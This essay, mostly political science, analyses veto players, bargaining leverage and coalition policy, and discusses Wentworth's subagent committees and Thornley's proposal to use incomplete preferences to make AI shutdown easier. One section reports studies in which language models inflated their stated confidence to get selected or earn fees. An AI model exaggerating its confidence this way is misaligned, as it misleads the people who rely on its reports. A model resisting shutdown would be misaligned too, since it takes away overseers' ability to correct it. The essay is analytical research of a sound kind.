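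Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, used a much larger sample. They recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy from more than 1,000 country reports, covering 13 countries between about 1985 and 2005. On average, a government introduced about 18 reforms a year.

Across all governments, the ideological distance between the outermost parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. Recessions raised the number by about a quarter, and governments also introduced more reforms when their positions were further from those of the governments before them.

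Distance between the parties did matter in minimal winning cabinets, which are majority coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. The predicted number of reforms in these governments fell from about 21 to 14 a year as the distance rose from its smallest to its largest value. This makes sense, because every party in such a government has a veto. If a coalition has more parties than it needs for a majority, the other parties can sometimes outvote one of them. A government without a majority needs votes from the opposition, so parties outside the government may have vetoes too. When Tsebelis analysed the three types of government separately, the effect he found was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, although he had argued that all governing parties, and only those, should usually count as veto players in all three.

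Even a formal veto can be useless if others can bypass it. When President François Mitterrand of France refused to sign decrees from a government led by his opponents, its majority reintroduced the measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, an agent that must approve the use of one tool cannot block an action if another agent can do the same thing with a different tool.

Counts of reforms measure how much policy changes, not how extreme it is. Studies of public finances come closer to measuring extremity. Tsebelis reports that Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players kept their existing fiscal patterns. Italy, which had high debt, kept running high deficits, while Switzerland, which had low debt, kept its deficits low. Daniel Treisman found something similar in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems, which have many veto players, were associated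 with low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

Tsebelis treats these findings as evidence against the shared-cost explanation of overspending, which predicts larger deficits wherever more players share the bill. That conclusion is too strong. Treisman himself argues that collective action problems encouraged deficit spending in many developing countries, and that federalism then made it hard to stop. Members who each control a programme can push total spending up, and their vetoes can later block cuts.

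### A committee of subagents with vetoes

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a single agent with no utility function may still behave sensibly if it acts like a committee whose members all have vetoes. For example, such an agent might refuse to trade a mushroom pizza for an anchovy pizza, and also refuse the reverse trade. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it neither prefers one pizza to the other nor treats them as equally good.

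Two subagents could explain this behaviour. One prefers mushroom, the other prefers anchovy, and each vetoes any swap that makes it worse off. These vetoes stop anyone from taking the agent's money by leading it around in a circle of swaps. Wentworth argued that committees like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

In Tsebelis's terms, both pizzas are in the unanimity core, so the agent keeps whichever is the default. If the agent has no pizza and must choose one, the vetoes don't determine which, so it needs another rule.

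Wentworth later changed his mind, partly because of the conversation retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that the subagents would gain by signing away some of their vetoes, until together they acted like a single agent with one utility function. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to swap it for another if both agree. The table shows how much utility each person gets from each topping.

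| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | cheese | anchovy | mushroom | pepperoni | sausage |
| David | cheese | mushroom | pepperoni | anchovy | sausage |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and the only offer is anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and the only offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The pair would then rank the pizzas in a single order, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

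The contract might be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni, each on a different evening. With both vetoes in place, David's total utility over the 80 evenings is 200 and John's is 100. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David's total would fall to 180 and John's would rise to 200, so David would refuse to sign.

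Wentworth's solution is a lottery in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one in three. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and pepperoni in effect replaces mushroom on 20 pizzas. David can expect 220 and John 120, so both gain.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose a committee prefers B to A, but has no preference between C and either of them. It can adopt a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another, with the probabilities set so that it ends up with C as often as before. It then gets B more often and A less often, which every subagent prefers. Missing preferences of this kind are therefore unstable if the subagents can make contracts. Once they are filled in, a single utility function can describe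 the committee's choices.

If the argument is right, vetoes are a poor long-term safeguard against extreme behaviour. They keep the committee at the default whenever its members disagree, which makes it cautious, but once the members agree to the contract, it pursues the best available option in one shared ranking. Subagents with linear utilities could then settle many issues by choosing one member's ideal outcome. A subagent meant to veto dangerous plans might also let some through in exchange for something it valued more.

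Wentworth returned to the question because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. An agent with no preference between being shut down earlier and later would have little reason to resist. If the agent's parts could gain by filling in the missing preference, this protection might disappear.

### Would the subagents really sign?

Wentworth and his co-author present the argument as an informal sketch and list several weaknesses. The subagents in the example are far-sighted when they sign a contract about future swaps, but short-sighted when they consider a swap, never accepting a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. They must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no lottery that both find attractive. If their expectations or circumstances change, a fixed contract may no longer suit them.

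Thornley's main objection is that a far-sighted agent does not need the contract. If it knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can plan to make both swaps and end up with pepperoni, while still lacking a preference between mushroom and anchovy in other situations. An agent too short-sighted to foresee the second swap won't notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth replied that a far-sighted agent following such a plan would fill in its missing preferences anyway, one decision at a time.

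Thornley's objection is convincing against the claim that any capable agent must end up with a single utility function. It is less reassuring about AI systems in practice because, as Wentworth and his co-author point out, a designer or a training process can select for long-term results even when the agent itself is short-sighted. Training that rewards good results over many swaps could remove the vetoes without any negotiation between the subagents.

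Another objection concerns choices that no later swap can reverse. Two people on a desert island may each want the only seat in a rescue boat, and neither will agree to let the other have it. A deal is still possible, because a coin toss would give each a better chance of rescue than an argument that leaves both behind. As with Alice and Bob's cake, the harder problem is getting the loser to keep the agreement.

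The pizza contract has the same weakness. If the lottery cancels David's veto, he ends up with 180, less than the 200 he would have had without a contract. If it leaves his veto in place, John gets 80 instead of 100. Either way, the contract needs enforcement. In a system of separate agents, code that controls their permissions could enforce it. Subagents inside a single model would need some internal equivalent.

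In larger committees, a pair may lose by giving up its vetoes while everyone else gains, a problem that Uslaner and Davis identified. The members might therefore need one contract that covers them all. Evidence from markets suggests that such contracts can be hard to arrange. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximiser. If they are right, Wentworth and his co-author observe, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. If those gains exist and nobody has collected them, that is probably partly because it is hard to design the contracts and persuade people to sign them. AI agents might negotiate much more easily, which would make their vetoes less stable than those of people.

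## What gives the most extreme member leverage?

An extreme position does not by itself give a member power. When three agents with ideal points of 3, 5 and 8 vote by majority, the result is 5, and it would still be 5 if the third agent wanted 10. To move the result, an extreme member needs some other advantage, such as votes the others need or the right to make proposals. Moderate members can use most of these advantages too, and each disappears under certain conditions.

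### Votes that others need

Suppose A and B have 49 votes each, C has 2, and a decision needs 51. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together. The Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's voting power as the share of all possible joining orders in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here the second member to join always does so. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have an index of one third, even though C has only 2 votes.

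C's power depends on nobody being able to replace it. If two of B's votes go to a fourth member, D, then A can reach 51 with either C or D, and C's index falls to one sixth. If those two votes go to A instead, A has a majority alone and C has no power. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) found that in a bargaining model of weighted voting, power is proportional to votes because members with few votes can usually stand in for members with many. That doesn't apply to the committee with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where nobody can stand in for C.

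The index treats every order as equally likely and ignores what members want. Suppose A's ideal point is 3, B's is 5 and C's is 9. C would do best to partner with B, but B can also form a majority with A, whose ideal point is closer. If C's ideal point were 4, it would be the middle member with the same two votes, and majority voting would give it exactly what it wanted.

An extreme member has neighbours on only one side, so its threat to join a different coalition is usually weak. But if the other members, A and B, refuse to work with each other, every possible majority includes the extreme member, C, which can then demand a lot from either. This is the usual worry about small radical parties in coalition governments.

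### A default it can live with

A member that does well without a deal can hold out for a better one. Suppose A and B divide one unit, and would get *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> without an agreement. If A's share is *x*, the Nash bargaining solution maximises (*x* − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(1 − *x* − *d*<sub>B</sub>), which gives

*x* = (1 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2

If neither A nor B would get anything without a deal, A gets 0.5. If A would get 0.4 without a deal and B would get nothing, A gets 0.7, because the deal adds 0.6 and they share this gain equally.

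Being extreme helps a member only if the default is on its side. In the earlier example with three vetoes and a default of 10, the agent at 3 could get the agent at 8 to accept a setting of about 6. An agent at 9 in its place would accept nothing below 8. But if the default is 1, wanting 9 instead of 8 doesn't help, because the agent at 3 still rejects anything above 5. So a company that keeps the old version of its software whenever its agents disagree strengthens the agent that most dislikes change, while a company that releases the new version after an hour of deadlock strengthens the agent most eager to release it.

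Leverage also depends on when the members would receive the default. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, derived Nash's solution from models in which two sides take turns making offers and settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. If they are only impatient, the relevant default is what each receives while the talks continue. In that case, if A could get 0.4 only by walking away for good, that option would not raise its share above an even split, because A would not give up 0.5 to get 0.4.

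A member can also gain by overstating its default, as Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper about AI systems with two owners. If A's true default is 0.2, it should get 0.6, but if it convinces B that the default is 0.4, it gets 0.7. Members can't do this if everyone can check the defaults.

### Caring about only one issue

Suppose the coding agent (A) puts all 100 of its points of concern on database access, while the reviewing agent (B) spreads its points equally over testing, logging and access. As before, A wants 1 on every issue, B wants 0, the default is 0.5 and utilities are linear. A loses nothing by giving way on testing and logging. In the Nash solution, testing and logging go to 0, as B wants, and access goes to 1, as A wants. A's payoff rises from 50 to 100 and B's from 50 to about 67.

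The Kantian delegates in Hendrycks's moral parliament won in a similar way, by caring intensely about preventing one outcome and conceding on wellbeing. An agent that cares about only one issue can get everyone to agree to an extreme result on it.

This leverage shrinks if the other members care about the same issue. If B puts 60 points on access and 20 each on testing and logging, access ends at about 0.67. If B puts all 100 points on access, it stays at 0.5. A also needs something to concede. If the default already sets testing and logging at 0, B has no reason to let access rise above 0.5.

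### Exaggeration

When a system averages its members' reports, a member can gain by exaggerating. If two members want 0.2 and 0.8 and both report honestly, the result is 0.5. If the member at 0.8 reports 1.0, the result is 0.6. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging "assigns voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

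Exaggerating helps a member only while the others report honestly. The member at 0.2 can report 0, which brings the average back to 0.5. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out where this process ends when members want different settings. Those who want more than the final result report the top of the scale, those who want less report the bottom, and at most one member reports anything in between.

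When all members report strategically, the most extreme member loses the extra influence it had over an honest average, because moderate members have more room to exaggerate. For example, if three members want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their honest average is 0.6. Their strategic reports are 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.5. The result would still be 0.5 if the third member wanted 1.0.

With three or more members, taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate on a single issue. In the same example, the median is 0.5. The member at 0.9 can't raise it by reporting 1.0, and a report below 0.5 would lower it. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that honesty is always a best strategy under this rule if preferences are single-peaked.

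A common compromise is to discard the highest and lowest reports and average the rest, as in figure skating. Louis and his co-authors prove that members still have reason to exaggerate unless only the median report remains. Discarding reports can also make the result more extreme. If five members truthfully report that they want 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the average of all five is 0.63, the average without the highest and lowest is about 0.68, and the median is 0.9.

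| Rule | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As the rule discards more reports, the result moves closer to what the middle member wants, which in this group is close to an extreme. In laboratory experiments with groups of five, Louis and colleagues also found that results became more extreme as they discarded more reports.

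The median is harder to apply when several issues share a budget. Suppose each of three members wants to split the budget equally between a different pair of projects. The median for each project is half of the budget, so the three medians add up to 150% of it. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) studies a rule that scales the medians to fit the budget, but scaling gives members a reason to lie again. In one of the paper's examples, a member wants shares of 20%, 20% and 60%. If everyone is honest, the result is 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%, but if the member reports 35%, 35% and 30%, it gets exactly what it wants.

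People may not find such tricks. None of Puppe and Rollmann's participants managed to exploit the scaled median, although many exaggerated under the averaging rule when they could easily see how. The scaled median also gave participants a higher total payoff. Choosing one member's report at random would remove any incentive to lie, but the chosen report might be the most extreme.

### The right to propose

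*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) gives the standard account of how much a proposer can gain. In a simple version of its model, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide one unit, and the members accept or reject the proposal by majority vote, without amending it. If they reject it, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the value of the unit is multiplied by a discount factor δ < 1.

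With three members, each expects 1/3 on average from another round, which is worth δ/3 now. The proposer offers δ/3 to one other member, gives the third nothing and keeps 1 − δ/3. If δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. In a very large group, the proposer must win over almost half of the members but still keeps about 0.55.

These shares would be the same whatever the proposer's aims, so an extreme proposer gains as much as a moderate one. The proposer's advantage disappears if every member must agree and nobody minds waiting, because each member would then insist on 1/3. Members who often get to propose are also less attractive partners, because they expect to do well in later rounds and so require a larger offer.

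Amendments reduce the proposer's advantage. In an experiment based on this model, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found more equal divisions when members could amend proposals, although proposers still got more than their partners. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) argues that the advantage is also limited because proposers often find it hard to tell which partners would accept the least.

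The right to propose also mattered in Fuad Ali's experiments with language models (*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, 2026). Three representatives, all played by the same model, each tried to get as many points as possible for their own group, and one of them chose the only plan that came to a vote. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 representatives passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, and all 15 left some group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity they passed only two, both of which benefited every group.

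Having a veto did not make up for being unable to propose. In one game played by a Qwen model under a unanimity rule, the second representative asked for a plan that would have given the three groups 51, 58 and 60 points. The proposer instead offered a plan that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and the groups received their default payoffs of 41, 42 and 42. The veto saved the second group from a loss, but its representative could not put the better plan to a vote.

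### Sending a delegate more extreme than oneself

Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a principal may get a better deal by sending a delegate who is less eager to reach one. Suppose a joint project is worth 10 to each of two companies and costs 12. If honest delegates share the gain equally, each company pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. If the first company sends a delegate who values the project at only 6, the delegates see a total gain of 4 and split it equally. The first company then pays 4 and the second pays 8, so the first is really 6 ahead and the second only 2. But if both companies send delegates who value the project at 5, the delegates reject it and neither company gains anything.

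*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) shows that the best kind of delegate depends on how many votes a proposal needs. When it needs nearly all of them, a reluctant delegate gets better terms, as Schelling argued. When it needs only a few, a coalition can tax the members outside it and give them nothing. Coalitions then prefer delegates who are keen on the project, because keen delegates will pay more towards it. Principals therefore send keener delegates to avoid being left out.

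Gibbs and Judd find in *Representation in Collective Policymaking* that, on a single left-right scale, many principals would prefer a more central delegate. Extreme proposers need votes from the centre. A central delegate improves what centrists can expect if they reject an extreme proposal, so proposers have to moderate their offers.

Harstad's model assumes that everyone can see what the delegates want. Two companies whose AI agents negotiate usually can't read each other's instructions, so a secret instruction to hold out for more helps only once the other agent learns to expect it. The company giving the instruction must also be unable or unwilling to overrule its agent at the last minute. It is unclear whether people would instruct AI agents to hold out for more. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research in which people bargained more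 fairly through a programmed agent, and other work in which people behaved more selfishly when they delegated.

### Beliefs that turn out to be right

If the members disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want, an efficient agreement can give them weights that change over time.

Critch illustrates this with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Splitting it evenly would give each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second deal, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

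Critch proves that every efficient policy for a jointly owned machine multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice has nine times Bob's weight, because her beliefs gave that observation nine times the probability his did.

This is bad for an overconfident extreme member. Suppose it is 90% sure of each of ten events, a moderate member gives each a probability of 50%, and five of them happen. If the two started with equal weights, the moderate member now has about 165 times the extreme member's weight. The extreme member would still have gladly signed the agreement, because it expected nine of the ten events to happen, which would have given it about 40 times the moderate member's weight.

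However, the extreme member may be lucky at first. If the first event happens, that member has 9/14 of the total weight, and the machine might make an irreversible decision in its favour before its forecasts start to fail. An extreme member that predicts well can keep or even gain influence, because the weights depend on its forecasts and not on its aims.

If the members share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Critch also assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, a member that learned of the disagreement might change its mind, or pretend to believe something else to get better terms.

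### What designers set and what training could produce

A designer sets how many votes each member has, how many votes a decision needs, who may propose, and what happens if members don't agree. The designer also chooses how the system combines reports and whether weights change with forecast accuracy. A member's narrow concerns, reluctance to agree, exaggeration and overconfidence could instead arise in training without anyone intending them. For example, training that rewards a reviewing agent only for catching security flaws might produce a member that concedes on everything else.

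There is evidence that language models exaggerate when it benefits them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 when the system used it to help decide which agents to select. Rewarding accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the agents whose reports could affect selection still exaggerated enough to be selected. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The model was told its true chance of success on each task, yet it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

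Models don't always take such opportunities. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models gave advice to a listener whose interests differed from their own. Without further guidance, they reported the truth plus a fixed amount for their own bias, which a listener who knew the bias could subtract. But honesty was also the more profitable choice in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence about what the models would do when exaggeration is more profitable. All three studies used incentives supplied by the researchers, so they show that models can respond to such incentives but not that training gives models a lasting tendency to exaggerate.

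The people who supply the training data can exaggerate too. Many companies train models on people's judgments of which answers are better, and combining these judgments raises the same problems as combining members' reports. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, which we can describe in terms of detail and brevity. One person values only detail and another only brevity. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. If both people report honestly, the balanced answer has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If the first person pretends to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, their reports on brevity cancel out and the detailed answer wins, 0.75 to 0.5.

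Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing training method. They also prove that with *k* people, any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. They propose using a median of the estimated preferences, which nearly removes the incentive to lie if there is enough data and the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Detail and brevity don't meet that last condition, because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

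## Do coalition governments follow their most extreme party?

Coalition governments provide some of the best evidence on whether an extreme member can move a group's decisions toward its own position, because parties state publicly what they want and researchers can compare this with what their governments do. Coalition policies usually end up somewhere between the partners' positions. A party can get policy closer to what it wants in areas where it runs the ministry and its partners can't easily check its work, so an extreme party has its best opportunity there.

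### Where policy could end up

Suppose a parliament with 100 seats must set immigration policy on a scale from 0 (most open) to 10 (strictest). The Left party has 40 seats and wants a policy of 2, the Centre party has 40 seats and wants 5, and the Right party has 20 seats and wants 9. Centre and Right form a government.

One theory is that policy follows the median legislator, who here belongs to the Centre party, because majority votes on a single issue favour the member in the middle. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield wrote in 1990 that the party in this position could go on holiday and still expect its policies to become law. If so, policy stays at 5 whether or not the Right party is in government.

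Laver also developed a rival theory with Kenneth Shepsle, one of the political scientists behind the law of 1/*n*. They argued that cabinet ministers are too busy, and know too little about other departments, to interfere much in a colleague's field, so each minister sets policy in her own field as her party wants. Immigration policy would be 9 if the Right party ran the responsible ministry and 5 if the Centre party did.

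The remaining possibility is that the partners compromise. Researchers usually average the partners' positions, weighted by seats, which gives (40 × 5 + 20 × 9)/60, or about 6.3. Some give all partners equal weight.

| Theory | Immigration policy | Drift from the Centre party's 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median legislator decides | 5 | 0 |
| Minister decides, Centre holds the ministry | 5 | 0 |
| Minister decides, Right holds the ministry | 9 | 4 |
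| Compromise weighted by seats | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Compromise with equal weights | 7 | 2 |

A compromise therefore also causes some drift, though much less than control by an extreme minister does. None of the theories predicts overshoot, because each puts policy at one party's ideal point or between two parties' ideal points.

### Ministries as a logroll

Ministerial control is a form of logrolling. Each party gets its way in the fields it runs and leaves its partners alone in theirs, as American industries did with tariffs in 1930. Parties typically receive ministries in proportion to their seats. Mainstream parties often get ministries that match their programmes, according to *The quantitative and qualitative allocation of ministerial portfolios to European radical right* (2025). Greene and Jensen (2016) found that a party's interest in an issue affects which ministries it gets, but less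 so when the partners disagree about the issue. This may limit drift toward an extreme party, since its partners are likely to disagree with it about the issues it cares about most.

Bäck, Müller and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies* that giving each party its own field can leave both partners worse off than a compromise. Suppose party A wants 0 on both economic and social policy, party B wants 10 on both, and each judges the result by its straight-line distance from its ideal point. A runs the economic ministry and B the social one. If each sets its own policy at its ideal, the result is 10 away from both parties' ideal points. If each promises to set its own policy at 5 and does so, the distance falls to about 7.1 for both.

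| Who keeps the promise | Economic policy | Social policy | A's distance | B's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Only B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Only A | 5 | 10 | 11.2 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a minister can even break her promise without admitting it, by claiming that new circumstances have made the agreed policy unworkable. Her partners lack the experts to dispute this.

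Ministerial control hurts the partners less if each cares mainly about the field it runs. Suppose their losses are quadratic and each gives its own field three times as much weight as the other field. Both would then be as happy with policies of 0 and 10 as with 5 and 5, but they would prefer 2.5 and 7.5, a compromise that leans towards the minister's position in each field.

### What happens to ministers' bills

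The simplest test would be to place each new law on a scale and see which theory's prediction comes closest. That is very hard to do for hundreds of technical laws, so Martin and Vanberg (2014), in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, counted changes to bills. For 1,109 government bills from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, covering roughly the 1980s and 1990s, they compared the version the minister introduced with the version that came out of parliamentary review.

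Martin and Vanberg assumed that ministers introduce the bills their own parties would like, because a new bill is a chance to impress supporters even if coalition partners will later change it. If policy follows the coalition's compromise, parliament should rewrite a bill more heavily the further the minister's party is from that compromise. If policy follows the median legislator, the amount of rewriting should depend instead on how far the minister's party is from the median party. If ministers decide policy, neither distance should affect how heavily parliament rewrites the bill.

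To measure the distances, Martin and Vanberg used surveys from 1989 and 2003 in which experts placed each party on 20-point scales. The surveys covered five policy areas, and about 69% of the bills fell in a single area, tax and welfare. The experts also rated how much each party cared about each area, so the compromise is an average weighted by both seats and these ratings.

For a bill of average length, with 24 articles, the predicted number of changed articles rose from 5.4 when the minister's party was very close to the compromise to 8.1 when it was 4 points away. Distance from the median party seemed to have about half as much effect, but this effect shrank and lost statistical significance when Martin and Vanberg considered both distances together. Distance from opposition parties had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that the minister's own partners were responsible for the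 changes.

This is strong evidence that ministers did not simply dictate policy in these three countries. It is weaker evidence that laws ended up at the compromise, because the study counts changes to bills without measuring their direction. If laws did end up there, an extreme party's bills were rewritten the most, but moderate ministers' bills would also have moved some way towards the extreme partner.

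### Holding partners to the deal

All three parliaments have strong powers to examine and amend bills. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, had already argued that parliamentary review lets coalition partners police each other's ministers. Review works best when committees specialise in the same fields as the ministries, can demand documents and witnesses, and can rewrite bills themselves. It is less useful if a minister can declare a bill urgent, reject amendments, or force a yes-or-no vote on the original text.

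Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *Coalition Government, Legislative Institutions, and Public Policy in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested whether these powers affect policy itself. They analysed changes in social protection in 15 countries and found that strong parliaments favoured a compromise among all the coalition partners, while weak ones favoured the party that held the ministry.

An earlier version of the study, *Government Responsiveness, Legislative Institutions, and Unemployment Policy in Parliamentary Democracies*, gives detailed estimates for unemployment benefits only. It covers up to four decades in each country and measures parties' positions from their election manifestos. Suppose the government as a whole moves one unit to the right on economic policy while the minister's party stays where it is. The estimates imply that benefits would fall by about 0.19 points, on an index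 that runs up to about 15, if parliament is as strong as Germany's, but would hardly change if it is as weak as France's.

Even in weak parliaments, partners had some protection. When a minister's party moved sharply to the left but the coalition as a whole ended up well to the right of it, the model predicted no significant change in benefits. The partners could apparently block a change they strongly opposed but not get the one they wanted. In both strong and weak parliaments, shifts in the parties' positions affected benefits within a year. Martin and Vanberg found no significant long-term effects, so the study gives no sign of a slow drift that continues after the parties have stopped moving.

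Bäck and colleagues counted more than 2,000 important social and economic reforms by coalition governments in nine Western European countries between 1985 and 2005. If ministers decide policy, they should make more reforms when their party's positions are further from those of the previous minister's party, because they have more to change.

In a parliament as weak as Ireland's, one extra unit of distance was associated with about nine more reforms per government and policy area, compared with an average of about 13. In parliaments as strong as those of Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, it made almost no difference.

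Bäck and colleagues also expected the position of the coalition as a whole to matter more in strong parliaments, but it mattered less. They attribute this to ministers shelving bills that they expect their partners to rewrite. If so, strong review would stop a minister from moving policy towards her own party, but it would not help her partners move it towards the compromise. The default would stay in place, as it does when veto players disagree. However, the study counts only reforms that governments adopted, so Bäck and colleagues are inferring that bills were shelved.

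Parties can also monitor a partner's ministry from inside by appointing one of their own politicians as a junior minister. *Reassessing the Role and the Benefits of Junior Ministers in Coalition Governments* (2025), which draws on interviews, personal calendars and coalition agreements, finds that junior ministers from rival parties in Israel do little to monitor the minister. Some don't need to, and others are busy protecting their own freedom to make policy. Danish governments have tried giving several ministries overlapping responsibilities where the partners disagree. Klüser found that unclear responsibilities can stop ministers from starting legislation, which again favours the default.

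### How much a small partner counts

If coalition partners compromise, an extreme party's effect depends on its weight in the compromise. Albarello (2023), in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*, estimated these weights for 107 coalition governments in nine Western European countries between 1945 and 1998. He compared the parties' manifestos with the governments' announced joint programmes on a left–right scale from −100 to 100.

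In his basic model, a partner's weight is proportional to its share of seats raised to a power *b*. If *b* is 1, weights are proportional to seats, and if *b* is 0, all partners count equally. The estimate of *b* was 0.13, and the data ruled out 1 but not 0. By this estimate, a party with four times its partner's seats has only about 1.2 times the partner's weight. In the immigration example, equal weights would move the compromise from 6.3 to 7, closer to the small Right party.

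But an extreme party usually has two disadvantages. The prime minister's party had much more influence than its partners, and parties further from the median legislator had somewhat less, though the evidence for this second effect is weaker. Albarello illustrates both effects with two parties of equal size, one at the median and the other 20 points to its left. If the central party leads the government, it has 86% of the weight and policy ends up about 3 points left of the median. If the left party leads, it has 79% of the weight and policy ends up about 16 points left.

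Albarello also asked whether partners could demand more for joining a government whose other members were mostly on the opposite side of the median, and found no such effect. Even his model with seats, leadership and distance from the median explains only about 17% of the variation in the governments' positions, so these weights predict any particular government's position poorly.

The model can't detect overshoot properly because it assumes that each joint programme reflects an average of the partners' positions. It does allow for a constant gap between the programme and that average, and the joint programmes were about 8 points further right than the averages implied. Coalitions may have overshot, or parties may simply write differently when they are trying to win votes than when they are about to govern.

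Seats seem to matter more in Martin and Vanberg's study of bills, where weighting parties by seats fitted the data better than weighting them by a standard measure of bargaining power. The two studies measure different things, since a joint programme sets out promises that parties then try to carry out through bills. Voters seem to expect something in between. *Coalition Policy Perception* finds that they think larger and more central parties have more influence, but that small parties have more than their size would suggest.

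Radical parties do worse than others when coalition partners divide up the ministries, often receiving fewer than their size predicts (Sprang 2026, *Radical Weakness*). Sprang attributes this mainly to their weak bargaining position, and less to their choosing to trade ministries for policy concessions. His explanation fits the earlier point that a party at the end of the scale has few alternative partners.

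### Radical-right parties in government

Most of the direct evidence on extreme partners is about the radical right, whose main issues are nationalism and immigration. In Western Europe, these parties have usually governed with the centre right. *The impact of Populist Radical Right Parties on socio-economic policies* (Röth, Afonso and Spies, 2018) describes the likely deal as a logroll. The centre right gives way on immigration, and in return the radical right supports its economic reforms. But many radical-right voters are working class and depend on pensions and other benefits, so their party has a reason to resist welfare cuts.

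Röth and colleagues studied governments in 17 countries from 1970 to 2010, including 19 that had radical-right parties in the cabinet or relied on their votes in parliament. These 19 cut welfare less than similar governments that favoured free markets, and the difference grew the longer a government lasted. Governments with radical-right support that lasted more than three years kept benefits about the same or raised them slightly.

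On average, radical-right support had no statistically significant effect on deregulation. But among long-lasting governments, those without the radical right deregulated much more than those with it. Bringing in a party that was extreme on immigration therefore seems to have made economic policy more moderate. The evidence for long-lasting governments is limited because only five of the 19 lasted more than three years, and two of those were in Switzerland, where the radical right shares power with all the major parties.

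Chueri (2021), in *Social policy outcomes of government participation by radical right parties*, found by contrast that radical-right parties in government contribute to welfare cuts overall, though the effects depended on whether a programme served people regarded as deserving. The two results may be compatible. Röth and colleagues measured the generosity of pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits, which a party could protect while helping to cut programmes for people its voters disapprove of.

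The radical right should gain the most from a logroll on immigration, and Denmark is a good example. From 2001 to 2011, liberal and conservative governments relied on the votes of the Danish People's Party, which held no ministries. In 2002, the government limited full social assistance to people who had lived in Denmark for seven years and largely ended family reunification for couples in which either partner was under 24. But the Liberals had campaigned for stricter rules before the 2001 election, so the People's Party's leverage can't explain the whole change.

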